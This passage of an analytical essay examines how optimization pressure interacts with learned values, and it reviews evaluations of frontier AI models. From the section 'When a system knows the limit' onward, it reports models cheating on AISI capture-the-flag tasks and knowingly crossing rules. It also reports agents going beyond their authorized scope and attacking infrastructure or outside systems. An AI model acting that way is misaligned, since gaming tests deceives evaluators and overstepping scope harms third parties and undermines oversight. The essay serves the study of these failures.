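The usual reply is that an image generator samples typical faces and doesn't search for extreme ones. Its errors matter in proportion to how often they occur, so one green face in 10,000 is a minor nuisance. Suppose someone instead uses it to generate 50,000 images and keeps the one that a learned scoring program rates as the best face. If that program rates green faces above all ordinary ones, the search will return a green face more than 99% of the time, even though the generator produces them no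 more often than before.

This reply shows only that good typical samples are weak evidence about what happens under a hard search. It doesn't show that learned values fail. Gao and colleagues' proxy reward models are a closer case because they also learned from examples. The models that were larger or had more training data withstood more optimization before they failed. How closely learned values must match the intended ones therefore depends on how hard the system optimizes, which fits Grace's view that the question is one of degree.

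She also doubts that developers will build systems that optimize as hard as they can. If hard maximization tends to produce results that users dislike, customers have a reason to prefer milder systems, just as many employers prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. But this incentive works only when users can see the damage. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning, which add search to a model that began by imitating typical text, can raise a visible score while something unmeasured gets worse.

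### When a system knows the limit

Tests of cheating come closer to measuring whether models act on the norms they recognize. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models cybersecurity tasks that require finding a hidden flag without going outside a defined scope. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), an automated monitor looked for attempts to break the rules or leave that scope, such as searching the internet for the solution or attacking the machine that ran the test. Every model tried to cheat in some runs, and AISI found no clear trend with capability. It concluded that the details of training substantially influence cheating.

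The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports cheating rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 11.4% and 12.6% of runs. GPT-5.4's figure comes from 475 runs, and if the other two had about as many, chance could explain the differences among OpenAI's models. All the rates are probably too low, because the monitor may have missed some attempts to cheat.

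In some runs, a model explicitly considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. A better grasp of the rules would not have helped in those runs. In other runs, the model's written reasoning didn't mention the question, and models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time when AISI asked them about it afterwards. So some of the cheating may come from misunderstanding.

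This may explain why the evidence on capability looks inconsistent. Stronger models tended to do better on the iPhone scenarios, and they had smaller gaps between visible and hidden test scores in *SpecBench*. Many of the failures in both came from overlooking something or lacking the skill to do it properly. The pattern is much less clear in AISI's tests, where a model could get the flag directly by a forbidden route.

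### Stating a limit or limiting the search

A written prohibition might have changed the behaviour of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, even though it would have told them nothing new. OpenAI later compared two setups on ExploitGym tasks and found that compromises of infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. One setup used the short, generic prompts that OpenAI gives research models during testing. The other used the system prompt (standing instructions) and the harness (the software that runs a model as an agent) from OpenAI's products.

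OpenAI's report calls the experiments preliminary. It attributes the fall to the ChatGPT harness in one passage and to the harness for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in another. The Codex prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. If the prompt caused much of the fall, it probably did so by making the model give more weight to a limit it could already recognize. In the formula, w would rise and k would stay about the same.

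The experiment can't establish this because OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together. The phrase "could fall" doesn't specify how large the typical reduction was, and the report omits the underlying rates and whether the models solved fewer tasks in the product setup.

An incident during one of AISI's tests also suggests that wording matters. AISI had given agents live internet access and listed several systems as out of scope, but had not explained how the agents could use the internet. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the simulated network. AISI thinks the missing instruction may have contributed.

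If stating a limit works as well as OpenAI's result suggests, it is clearly better than restricting the search. Suppose one plan in 1,000 solves a hard task honestly. Cutting the search from 1,000 plans to 10 reduces the risk of a rare violation about a hundredfold, but it also reduces the chance of finding an honest solution from 63% to 1%. A prompt that made violations a hundred times rarer and changed nothing else would reduce the risk by about as much and keep the chance of an honest solution at 63%. Real prompts may make honest solutions rarer too. When Ren and colleagues told models not to take shortcuts, the models completed fewer problems honestly.

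A hundredfold reduction may still not be enough for a very large search. Suppose 50% of agents would attack outside systems under the generic prompt, and the product setup reduces that to 0.5%. Among 1,200 independent agents, about six would still attack. If they could post what they found on a shared message board, other agents might follow, and the total could be much higher. A developer who relies on the prompt while making the search a hundred times larger could end up with about as much risk as before.

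Such results also may not carry over from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a more capable successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, reports that Astra is better at staying within its authorized scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. In another OpenAI comparison, quoted in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time and Astra never did. But AISI reported in September 2026 that Astra took unsanctioned actions more often in its simulations than earlier OpenAI models such as Sol.

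Both sets of results can be right, because the tests put the models in different situations. A model may keep to its limits more reliably on ordinary coding work but cross them more often when an attack would let it finish the task. To find out whether a better model needs less supervision, a developer would have to test it on tasks where breaking a limit helps it succeed, with the same prompt, permissions and search budget it will have in use.
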